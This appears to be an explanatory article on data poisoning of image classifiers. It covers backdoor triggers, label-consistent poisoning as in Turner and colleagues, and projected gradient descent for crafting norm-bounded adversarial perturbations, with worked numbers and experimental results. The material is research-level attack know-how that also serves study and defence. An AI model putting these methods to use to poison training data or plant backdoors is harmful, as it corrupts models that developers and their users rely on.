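# Adversarial Perturbations in Data Poisoning: Maximising Loss Under a Norm Bound

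## What are data poisoning and adversarial perturbations?

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to raise a classifier's error on that input. Poisoning happens before a model is trained, whereas researchers first studied adversarial perturbations on trained models. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) combined the two in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by adding adversarial perturbations to training images without changing their labels, which altered what a model learned from the images.

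### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its output depends on a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values using labelled examples and a loss function, which scores the classifier's output on one labelled image, with a low number for a good answer and a high number for a bad one. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the classifier gives the label "bird" a probability of 90% for a photograph of a bird, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

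Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average loss on the training set. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and gradient descent moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of images. Turner and colleagues point out that, with common loss functions, images the model currently gets wrong affect these steps more than images it already gets right. A few difficult images can therefore influence the finished model more than their number suggests.

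Much of the research on the subject uses CIFAR-10, a public dataset with 50,000 training images divided equally into ten classes, such as birds, cats and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers often report the number of poisoned images as a percentage of one class, so 300 altered bird images may be reported as 6% even though they make up only 0.6% of the training set.

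### Why the training data may not be trustworthy

Large collections of labelled images are expensive to make, so developers gather much of their data from strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, contrast this with ordinary computer security, which tries to keep outsiders out. An outsider can post altered files online and wait for a web scraper to collect them, or submit them to a service that accepts user contributions.

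*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) studies two such openings. The first is that the content at a web address can change after someone compiles a dataset and before someone else downloads it, for instance because the domain has expired and passed to a new owner. The second involves periodic snapshots of sites that anyone may edit, such as Wikipedia. The paper estimated that tampering by these routes is affordable, and proposed low-overhead defences.

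A few accidental errors in training data usually do a model little harm, so developers have had a fair excuse for not checking the data. But examples that somebody has chosen for their effect may do more harm.

### Three goals of poisoning

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning is meant to lower the victim model's accuracy on ordinary inputs until the model is useless. In an early example from 2008, researchers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on these messages began to reject legitimate mail.

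Targeted poisoning changes a model's predictions for particular test inputs that the attacker chose in advance, without affecting its overall accuracy. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this with images in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. One poisoned image was enough to control the prediction when the victim adapted an already trained network to a new task, but the attack needed about 50 when the victim trained the whole network.

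The third goal is to plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the victim model predict a chosen class (the target class) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) is present. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs in a training set and changed their labels to "speed limit". The trained network labelled a stop sign bearing the trigger as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On clean images, its average accuracy was comparable to that of a network trained on clean data, so it would have passed an ordinary validation test.

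Evaluating a backdoor attack therefore requires two measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the victim model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the test set contains 1,000 images of each of ten classes. The tester excludes the 1,000 bird images and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the model labels 4,500 of these as birds, the attack success rate is 50%.

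Some definitions include images from the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that runs over all test images. Under that formula, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% in the example above, just by classifying bird images correctly. The difference is small when an attack nearly always succeeds, but it matters when comparing weak attacks.

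### Adversarial perturbations against a finished model

Training changes a classifier's parameters while the images stay fixed. An attacker can instead keep a trained classifier's parameters fixed and calculate how its loss would change with each pixel value. The attacker can then work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the classifier fail.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a particular wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. They altered correctly classified photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the period, labelled them all as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Most Convolutional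 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a network recognises a panda in one picture but gives a wrong answer for another that looks identical to a human.

The ostrich misclassifications come from a class-targeted perturbation, which lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label. An untargeted perturbation raises the loss on the true label without aiming for a particular wrong class.

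Whether a perturbation fools these networks depends far more on its direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large, measured by standard deviation, reduced accuracy to zero on the networks they were computed for.

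They also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even one trained on entirely different images. Across pairs of digit classifiers, images made for one produced error rates from 2% to 87% on the other. This transfer matters for poisoning because the attacker computes the perturbations before the model he wants to influence exists.

### What counts as small

To limit the change, researchers use a norm to measure the distance between the original image and the altered one. Two norms are common in the literature. For example, if a grey image has three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and the altered version has values 103, 146 and 200, the differences are 3, −4 and 0.

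- The l_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The l_∞ norm is the largest single difference, regardless of sign: 4.

The l_p ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all images within l_p distance ε of it. With ε = 4, the altered image lies inside the l_∞ ball but outside the l_2 ball. For three pixels, the l_∞ ball is a cube, and each pixel can change by up to 4 regardless of changes to the others. The l_2 ball is a sphere, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

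Distances in the two norms are not directly comparable. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 1, the l_∞ distance is 1 but the l_2 distance is about 55. A bound also depends on the scale of the pixel values, so a bound of 8 for values between 0 and 255 is the same as a bound of 8/255 for values between 0 and 1.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a reason why such a tight bound still allows large effects. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n input values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The l_∞ distance remains ε however many inputs there are, but the effect grows with their number. For the same m, the total moves about a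 thousand times as far with 3,072 inputs as with three. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and changed the label that one large network gave to a photograph by shifting each value by 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

A norm only approximates how similar two images look to people. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose the l_∞ ball as a reasonable measure of similarity between images and left fuller measures to later research. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel sideways, for example, hardly changes how it looks but can put it far from the original in both norms. Mądry and colleagues also developed adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on perturbed inputs, recomputing them throughout training, so that it learns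 to resist small changes.

### The same computation on training images

Turner and colleagues describe a backdoor attack. The attacker takes some images of the target class, say birds, and perturbs each one within a norm bound so that an existing classifier has difficulty recognising it. The attacker then adds the trigger and keeps the label "bird". The perturbation is needed because a model can learn to classify ordinary, easily recognised birds with little reliance on the trigger.

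The attack involves two models. The crafting model is an already trained classifier that the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. The victim model is one that someone else later trains from scratch on the poisoned data, without reusing the crafting model's parameters. The attacker takes no part in that training and cannot change the images once it begins, so the images altered beforehand are the attacker's only influence on the victim model's parameters.

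In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts again when the victim model is in use, because someone has to put the trigger on an image to activate the backdoor. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. The test image needs only the trigger, so nobody has to compute a new perturbation for it, unlike in attacks on models that are already trained.

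An attacker's knowledge is separate from his control. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and training procedure and has access to data of the same kind. They argue that this is reasonable because most developers use standard architectures and public datasets exist for most purposes. The assumption still favours the attacker, and they also tested an attacker who uses a different architecture and a different dataset.

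"Clean-label" and "label-consistent" describe poisoned images whose labels look correct to a person. NIST instead defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker can alter the examples but does not control their labels. With malware, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared platform, but antivirus software assigns the label. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks. However, an attack could meet only NIST's definition if it altered an image so heavily that the original label no longer looked correct.

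The attack already appears in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an undated manuscript by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry that cites work up to 2018. Their 2019 paper has the same central method and many of the same experiments on CIFAR-10. They do not present the use of correctly labelled poison as new in either work. In the manuscript they credit Shafahi and colleagues with recently considering clean labels, and in the later paper they list further work under such names as "plausible" and "visually indistinguishable" poisoning. But those earlier attacks targeted chosen test images, and Turner and colleagues judged that these attacks could not be used directly to plant a backdoor.

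## Why must a correctly labelled poisoned image be hard to classify?

The backdoor attack in *BadNets* depends on wrong labels, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign with the trigger on it. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the dataset's ordinary images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried all 90 ways of labelling one digit as another. The networks failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of triggered digits, while their error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

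The trained networks seemed to contain separate detectors for the trigger. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters, which respond to small patterns in the image, appeared to detect only the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, three groups of units near the output were active only when the trigger was present.

In these experiments the attacker trained the network himself and could poison as many images as he liked. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary training run that the attacker did not control. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant a backdoor.

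### Finding the mislabelled images

A developer can find some of these images with little effort. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, a collection small enough to check by hand, and used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, of which 100 were poisoned. For most of the poisoned images, the classifier gave the attacker's label a probability near zero. In their earlier manuscript, Turner and colleagues report that the 300 images with the lowest probabilities included over 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random selection of 300.

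This filter is crude. Most of the poisoned images were not among the 300, and most of the 300 were unaltered images that a classifier trained on so little data could not recognise. But a person looking through the 300 would see a truck and then a ship, both labelled "bird" and both with the same small black-and-white square in the corner, which would be reason enough to search the rest of the data.

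### Correct labels alone make the attack fail

The attacker could try to avoid suspicion by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tested this for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. With fewer than 300, the attack was ineffective.

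They attribute the failure to the content of the images. A photograph of a bird contains enough information to predict the label "bird", and the network learns to use it from thousands of clean birds. It can then classify a bird with the trigger correctly while ignoring the trigger. When a truck is labelled "bird", however, its content suggests "truck" instead of the given label, and the trigger is the one thing it shares with the other poisoned images.

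The same difficulty arises in text classification. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) notes that adding the trigger to randomly chosen texts can succeed when attackers change the labels, but leaves room for improvement when the labels must be correct.

### A model with two features

A small logistic model shows why the content matters so much. Suppose a classifier only decides whether an image shows a bird, and bases its decision on two numbers. The content feature c is positive if the image looks like a bird and negative if it looks like something else. The trigger feature t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a margin m:

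m = w_c × c + w_t × t

It then converts the margin into a probability for "bird":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a positive margin gives more and a negative margin gives less.

For an image labelled "bird", the cross-entropy loss L is −ln p. The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), and the slope of the margin with respect to the trigger weight is t. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the loss with respect to the trigger weight:

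∂L/∂w_t = −(1 − p) × t

Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss. An image without the trigger has t = 0, so it doesn't change the trigger weight. An image with the trigger increases that weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the image's label.

Now suppose the classifier has learned to recognise birds but its trigger weight is still zero. The margin then comes entirely from the content, w_c × c.

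- An easily recognised bird has a content margin of 4. The classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.982, so the push on the trigger weight is 0.018.
- A perturbed bird that the classifier gets wrong has a content margin of −1. The probability is 0.269 and the push is 0.731, about 41 times as large.

At these values, 1,250 easy birds together push the trigger weight about as much as 31 hard ones. The same formula covers the standard attack, in which a truck labelled "bird" might have a content margin of −4, giving a push of 0.982. The wrong label therefore helps the attacker because it makes the image hard to classify, and he can get much of that effect with a correct label by making the image hard in another way. Turner and colleagues do this by perturbing the image before adding the trigger.

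The content weight also changes during training. Perturbed birds with a negative content feature lower this weight, but clean birds raise it again, so the network can still recognise ordinary birds when a modest number of images are poisoned. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, no clean images remained to raise the weight. The network then relied entirely on the trigger for that class and misclassified its images when the trigger was absent.

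The two-feature model is only an illustration with invented margins, and it leaves out at least three things. First, a real network has to learn what birds look like while it is learning about the trigger. Every image is hard early in training, so even easy birds briefly cause large updates towards using the trigger. Second, a large network can memorise individual images without using either the trigger or any general feature of birds. Third, the attacker computes the perturbation on the crafting model, and an image that is hard for that model may be easier for the victim model.

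### The loss with and without the trigger

If the explanation is right, the victim model should classify the poisoned images correctly only when the trigger is present. Turner and colleagues checked this by poisoning 300 images of cars with adversarial perturbations and tracking their loss during training. With the trigger, the perturbed images had a loss similar to that of clean images, and often much lower, but without it their loss stayed high throughout training. The other classes showed the same pattern.

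Without the trigger, the network had a high loss on these images even though it had trained on them with their correct labels. An ordinary network would also get many of them wrong, since perturbations often transfer, but this one had made about 100 passes through the training set (100,000 steps of 50 images each) and still had not learned from the images' content that they were cars.

The content was probably still learnable. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) reports that a network still performed well when every training image had an adversarial perturbation of up to 16/255 per pixel value. That network had no trigger to use instead, whereas in the attack by Turner and colleagues, the trigger offers an easier way to reduce the loss. Once the network uses the trigger, p is close to 1 for the poisoned images, so the network learns almost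 nothing else from them.

The loss curves are good evidence that the network relies on the trigger for these images. However, Turner and colleagues plotted them only for perturbed images, so the curves alone do not show that the difficulty of the images caused this reliance. Testing whether it did requires comparing the success rates of attacks that make images hard to different degrees and in different ways.

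### Blurred and noisy images

Turner and colleagues also tried making images hard to classify with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator converts a list of numbers into an image, and the other network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic. Similar lists produce similar images, so gradually changing the list for a frog into the list for a horse produces a smooth transition between the two animals.

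To poison a frog, they first searched for the list z₁ from which the generator G produced the image closest to that frog in the l_2 norm. They found a list z₂ for a horse in the same way, and then mixed the two:

x = G((1 − τ) × z₁ + τ × z₂)

The number τ sets how far the image moves towards the horse. (The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but in its figures τ = 0 gives the frog.) With τ = 0.2, the list is four fifths frog and one fifth horse. The attacker keeps the label "frog" on the poisoned image and adds the trigger.

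They chose τ = 0.2 after comparing four values with deer as the target class. At 0 and 0.1, the attack did about as well as adding the trigger to unaltered deer. At 0.2 and 0.3, it did substantially better with 300 poisoned images, but the images typically still looked like their class only up to 0.2. Even at τ = 0, the generator's copies differed noticeably from the originals, because it cannot reproduce a photograph exactly. This distortion did not help the attack without movement towards another class.

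Interpolation with τ = 0.2 usually worked better than the plain attack with correct labels, but adversarial perturbations generally worked better still, especially when Turner and colleagues allowed large perturbations. Both methods make images hard to classify, so the difference between their results needs explaining.

Once the victim model is in use, they explain, the attacker will put the trigger on a clear photograph of, say, a truck, and the model must classify it as a bird despite strong evidence for "truck". The model must therefore associate the trigger with birds strongly enough to outweigh everything else in the image. It learns such a strong association only from training images that contain strong evidence for a wrong class. Interpolated images tend to be blurry and contain little clear evidence for any class. Adversarial perturbations add features of other classes, even when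 a person cannot see them.

The two-feature model also illustrates this. Suppose training continues until a poisoned image reaches a total margin of 4, and the attacker then puts the trigger on a truck with a content margin of −4.

| Poisoned training image | Content margin | Trigger weight needed for a total margin of 4 | Probability of "bird" for the truck with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily recognised bird | 4 | 0 | 2% |
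| Bird with no usable content | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Bird with weak evidence for another class | −1 | 5 | 73% |
| Bird with strong evidence for another class | −4 | 8 | 98% |

To test their explanation, Turner and colleagues replaced the perturbation with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount. They used dogs as the target class and tried noise with standard deviations from 1 to 256. They added the trigger after the noise, so the noise could not hide it. A little noise made the attack somewhat more effective, but a lot made it much less effective.

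They take this result as support for their explanation. Light noise makes a dog harder to recognise but leaves most of its features in place. Heavy noise removes the features, and the network can then classify the image correctly with only a small weight on the trigger.

The result for heavy noise may also have occurred because the network learned to treat the noise itself as a sign of a dog, since only the poisoned images had noise and all of them were labelled "dog". The network would then have relied less on the trigger, and at test time only the trigger is present. The loss curves are evidence against this effect for adversarial perturbations, because the perturbed images kept a high loss when the trigger was missing. Turner and colleagues did not publish the same check for noisy images.

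The experiments show that perturbation works better than interpolation, and that the effect of noise reverses as the noise grows. The explanation for these results is still a conjecture. Turner and colleagues call it a hypothesis, and they did not measure how strongly the networks weighted the trigger against other evidence.

### Images that are hard without any perturbation

Altering an image may do more than make it hard to classify, so a cleaner test would only choose which images receive the trigger, without changing them in any other way. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Wicked Oddities*. They first asked why attacks with wrong labels work better than attacks with correct ones. They concluded, much as Turner and colleagues did, that an image sharing few features with the rest of its class is harder to learn, so a network trained on it relies more on the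 trigger.

Researchers ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by difficulty, using a trained network's errors, and put a striped trigger on 10% of the class. The attack success rate rose as they chose harder images. In further experiments, they measured difficulty by an image's distance from others of its class in the feature space of a network pretrained on different data. When they used a small patch as the trigger and again poisoned 10% of the class, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with randomly chosen images and about 92% with hard ones.

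The 45% for random images is surprisingly high compared with the results of Turner and colleagues, whose attack on unaltered, correctly labelled images exceeded 50% for only one class, even when they poisoned 25% of the class. The two groups used different networks and training procedures, so their figures are hard to compare. Comparing hard and random images within one paper is more reliable because everything else stays the same.

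In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of measuring how hard an image is to classify. They poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images without changing their labels. With a patch trigger, the attack's success rate was 37% when they poisoned random images, 53% when they poisoned images with a high loss, and 72% when they poisoned images that a network had often "forgotten", meaning it classified them correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. Clean accuracy was between 94% and 95% in all three cases.

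Forgetting was a better guide than loss, even though the push on the trigger weight depends directly on the loss at each step. This may be because a single measurement of the loss records how hard an image is at one moment, whereas the trigger weight builds up over the whole of training. An image that keeps becoming hard again would keep adding to that weight.

The choice of images mattered even more when the trigger was faint. Wu and colleagues also used a trigger that slightly reduces the number of shades of blue in an image. It succeeded about 1% of the time with random images, 28% with high-loss images and 74% with often-forgotten ones.

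These results support the claim that difficulty itself helps, even without a perturbation. They held less well when Nguyen and colleagues repeated their experiments on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with more classes and unequal numbers of images per class. With the patch trigger on 20% of the target class, the success rate was 6% for random images and at best 21% for hard ones.

### The trigger must also be easy to learn

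In the two-feature model, the push on the trigger weight is (1 − p) × t. The factor t represents a pattern that the network can detect and that is the same in every poisoned image. If the pattern differed from image to image, the pushes would go to different weights, and no weight would grow large.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, examine both requirements in a theorem. In their attack a perturbation is itself the trigger, so there is no separate patch. The theorem gives an upper limit on how often the victim model fails to predict the target class for an image with the trigger. This limit is low if the model fits the poisoned training set well, the training set is large and three conditions hold:

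- A network trained on clean data gives target-class images a low probability for their true label once they carry the trigger. In other words, the trigger makes them hard.
- The trigger is similar for images of different classes.
- The part of the model's output that comes from the poisoning is about the same for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger. Yu and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, this holds if the trigger is a "shortcut", a pattern so simple that a linear rule can separate the images that have it from those that do not.

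These conditions are sufficient for an attack to succeed under the theorem, but they may not be necessary. The theorem does not cover how training proceeds, so it complements the argument about 1 − p.

Yu and colleagues then tested the two ingredients separately on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training images and changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. They counted target-class images in the attack success rate, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10%. An adversarial perturbation alone reached 22%, because it made the images very hard to classify but varied too much between images for a simple rule to detect it. A shortcut alone reached 30%, because it was easy to detect but left the images easy to classify. A trigger that combined the two reached 93%. In the attack by Turner and colleagues, the patch serves as the shortcut, so the perturbation only has to make the images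 hard to classify.

Making the images hard to classify beforehand is only one way to plant a backdoor with correct labels. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists three approaches. One is to suppress the features that identify the class, as a perturbation does. Another, feature collision, gives a target-class image an internal representation in the network close to that of a different image. The third is to use a stronger trigger. In an early example, the attacker set the blue value of one particular pixel to zero in images of the target class, and the network learned to treat that pixel as evidence for the class.

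A strong trigger may itself make an image hard to classify. Yu and colleagues tested random noise as a trigger, adding the same pattern to every poisoned image. With changes of up to 16/255, a network trained on clean data had an average loss of 2.4 on images with the pattern, and the attack success rate was 12%. With changes of up to 32/255, the loss was 6.3 and the success rate 99%. But doubling the noise also made the pattern easier to detect, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of harder images from that of a clearer trigger.

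## How is the perturbation computed?

The attacker chooses the perturbations before someone else trains a model on the perturbed data, and whether they work depends on the trained model. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation (training the model) is nested inside another (choosing the perturbations).

### The problem the attacker would like to solve

Write x_i for a training image, y_i for its label and δ_i for the perturbation the attacker adds to it. Together, the perturbations make up δ. Training on the perturbed images produces the parameters

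θ(δ) = the θ that minimises Σ L(x_i + δ_i, y_i, θ)

Training the model on the perturbed images is the inner problem, and it produces parameters θ(δ). In the outer problem, the attacker searches within his norm bound for the perturbation δ that makes the trained model behave as he wants. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) states the outer problem for availability poisoning, where the attacker wants a high average loss on clean images. To plant a backdoor, he would instead want a low loss for the target label on images with the trigger and a low loss for the true label on images without it.

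For some simple models, the inner problem has an exact solution. Training a deep network, however, takes thousands of small steps, and the attacker would have to trace how changing one pixel affects every step.

A model with a single parameter w shows what this involves. Suppose w starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards a data value x. After one step w is 0.5x, and after two it is 0.75x, so the final w changes by 0.75 for each unit of change in x. The second step contributes 0.5 of this. The first step also contributed 0.5, but the second halved that to 0.25. Training for 100,000 steps produces 100,000 contributions, and the attacker has to track each one through all the later steps.

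In a real network, each contribution also depends on values calculated during that step, which the computer must store or recalculate. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, estimate that the most direct method needs terabytes of storage even for a network trained on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. The result is the gradient for just one update of δ, after which the attacker has to train the model again. Fowl and colleagues therefore called a direct solution intractable for neural networks. They report that an earlier shortcut, which replaces full training with a few steps, does not work against deep networks.

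### How far the direct approach has come

The direct approach has since become possible for small networks. Engstrom and colleagues reduced the storage by saving the state of training at only a few points and rerunning the steps in between as needed. For T training steps, the number of saved states grows as k × log_k(T), where the user chooses k, and the method runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With T = 100,000 and k = 10, it needs on the order of 50 saved states and six runs.

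With standard training procedures, even exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless, because the final model reacted too erratically to small changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues had to make training smoother, for instance by moving certain layers and scaling down the network's output.

When the method was used for availability poisoning on CIFAR-10, replacing 1,000 of 40,000 training images lowered the victim model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. In an ordinary training run without the smoothing changes, the same poisoned images lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

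These results show that the bilevel problem is now tractable, but they are weak evidence about clean-label backdoors because the attack had no norm bound, so each pixel could take any valid value, and the optimisation could also change the labels. Each update required several times the computation of an ordinary training run. The label-consistent attack avoids this computation by solving a simpler problem.

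### Replacing the victim model with a fixed one

The shortcut is to compute the perturbation against a crafting model whose training has already finished. Its parameters θ do not depend on the perturbations, so the inner problem disappears. For each image x with true label y, the attacker looks for

x_adv = the x' that maximises L(x', y, θ), subject to ‖x' − x‖_p ≤ ε

Here, ‖x' − x‖_p is the l_p distance between the two images. In the backdoor attack, the true label y is also the target class. The attacker therefore makes a bird look less like a bird to the crafting model, even though he wants the victim model to predict "bird" later. As in the two-feature model, the trigger is then the easier way to predict the correct label.

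The formula also treats each image separately. In the bilevel problem, the effect of changing one image depends on all the others, because they jointly determine θ(δ). With fixed parameters, the attacker can process the images one at a time, in any order. Fowl and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since a company protecting its users' pictures receives them gradually. A typical run on CIFAR-10, including training the crafting model, took about six hours on four graphics processors. They estimate that starting from an existing model and making only one attempt per image would cut this time by a factor of about eight.

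The simplified formula leaves out the trigger, the test images and the victim model, so a perturbation can solve it perfectly and still fail to plant a backdoor. It measures only how hard an image is for one model. The attacker has to assume that the image will be hard for the victim model too, and that the victim model will respond by relying on the trigger.

### A linear case solved by hand

For a linear classifier, the best perturbation has an exact formula. Take an image of a bird with three pixel values, (0, −1, 0), measured from mid-grey so that they can be negative. The classifier has weights w = (3, −4, 0), and its margin is

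m = 3 × 0 + (−4) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 4

A positive margin means "bird". The cross-entropy loss for this label is ln(1 + e^(−m)), also called the logistic loss, which is 0.018 here. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so maximising the loss means lowering the margin as far as possible. A change δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) alters the margin by

w · δ = 3δ₁ − 4δ₂

The third pixel has a weight of zero, so changing it achieves nothing.

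Let ε = 1. Under the l_∞ bound, each pixel can change by up to 1 independently of the others. The attacker lowers the first pixel by 1, because its weight is positive, and raises the second by 1, because its weight is negative. This reduces the margin by 3 + 4 = 7.

Under the l_2 bound, the squares of the pixel changes may add up to at most 1. Changing only the second pixel can reduce the margin by 4. Changing the first two pixels by equal amounts, about 0.707 each, reduces it by 4.95. The largest reduction comes from making the changes proportional to the weights, which gives δ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and a reduction of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. No change of that length can do better, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality w · δ is never below −‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, which is −5 here. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the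 corresponding result for a two-layer linear network.

| Bound with ε = 1 | Best change | Fall in margin | New margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.018 |
| l_2 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | −1 | 1.31 |
| l_∞ | (−1, 1, 0) | 7 | −3 | 3.05 |

The numbers 5 and 7 are the l_2 and l_1 norms of the weights (3, −4, 0), where the l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. In general, the largest reduction in the margin from a change within an l_p ball of radius ε is ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value of w · δ over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ 1. The dual of the l_p norm is the l_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l_2 is its own dual and the dual of l_∞ is l_1.

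The l_∞ perturbation reduces the margin more because the l_∞ ball contains more images than the l_2 ball with the same ε, not because l_∞ perturbations are more efficient. The change (−1, 1, 0) has an l_2 length of about 1.41, so it lies well outside the l_2 ball of radius 1. An l_2 perturbation of that length could reduce the margin by 7.07, slightly more than the l_∞ one.

The new margin of −1 equals the hard bird's margin in the two-feature model, where the push on the trigger weight was 0.731. The l_∞ change increases the push to 0.953, close to its limit of 1.

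### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network, the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels, so no pixel has a fixed weight. Near any given image, however, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker can compute this gradient with the same procedure used for the parameters during training, solve the linear problem for a small step, recalculate the gradient at the new image and repeat.

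This method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly misleading here, because the attacker climbs towards a higher loss. Each round has three parts:

1. Calculate g, the gradient of the loss L(x', y, θ) with respect to the pixels of the current image x'.
2. Take a step of size α. For an l_∞ bound, add α × sign(g), which moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. For an l_2 bound, add α × g/‖g‖₂, which moves the image a distance α along the gradient.
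3. If the image has left the allowed ball, project it, meaning move it to the nearest point of the ball.

The steps in part 2 have the same form as the best changes in the linear example, but use the gradient of the loss instead of the weights. The direction is reversed because the margin falls as the loss rises.

The projection is simple for both norms. Suppose the difference between the current image and the original is (6, −8, 0) and ε is 5. In the l_2 norm the difference has length 10, so the attacker halves every entry, which keeps the direction of the change and gives (3, −4, 0). In the l_∞ norm the attacker clips each entry to the range from −5 to 5, which can change its direction and here gives (5, −5, 0).

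The result must also be a valid image. If a pixel has the value 253 and the perturbation adds 5, the attacker clips the total from 258 to 255. Clipping can't push the image back out of the ball, because the original pixel was within the valid range and clipping only moves the new value closer to the original.

Turner and colleagues used 100 steps of size 1.5ε/100. With an l_2 bound of 300, each step covers 4.5, so all 100 could cover 450. If every step went in the same direction, the image would reach the edge of the ball on the 67th, leaving 33 steps to move along the edge towards a higher loss. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) describe a step size of ε divided by the number of steps as the general choice. With that setting, the image reaches the edge only if every step goes in the same direction.

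PGD does not guarantee the highest loss in the ball. The loss of a deep network can have many peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one. Researchers often repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result, as Stevinson and colleagues did with five starts of 50 steps each. In their small linear networks, they could also compare PGD's perturbation with the exact solution. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0 for random perturbations. This close match is reassuring, but linear networks are the easiest case.

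For deep networks, more gradient steps produce stronger perturbations, as measured by their effect on victim models. Fowl and colleagues perturbed the entire CIFAR-10 training set with an l_∞ bound of 8/255 and measured how accurately a network trained on it classified clean images. Accuracy was about 95% without poisoning and 76% with perturbations from a single gradient step. With PGD, it was 17% after 50 steps, 10% after 100 and 6% after 250, so the first 50 steps account for most of the effect. These networks had no backdoor, so the experiment did not measure how much additional steps would raise an attack success rate.

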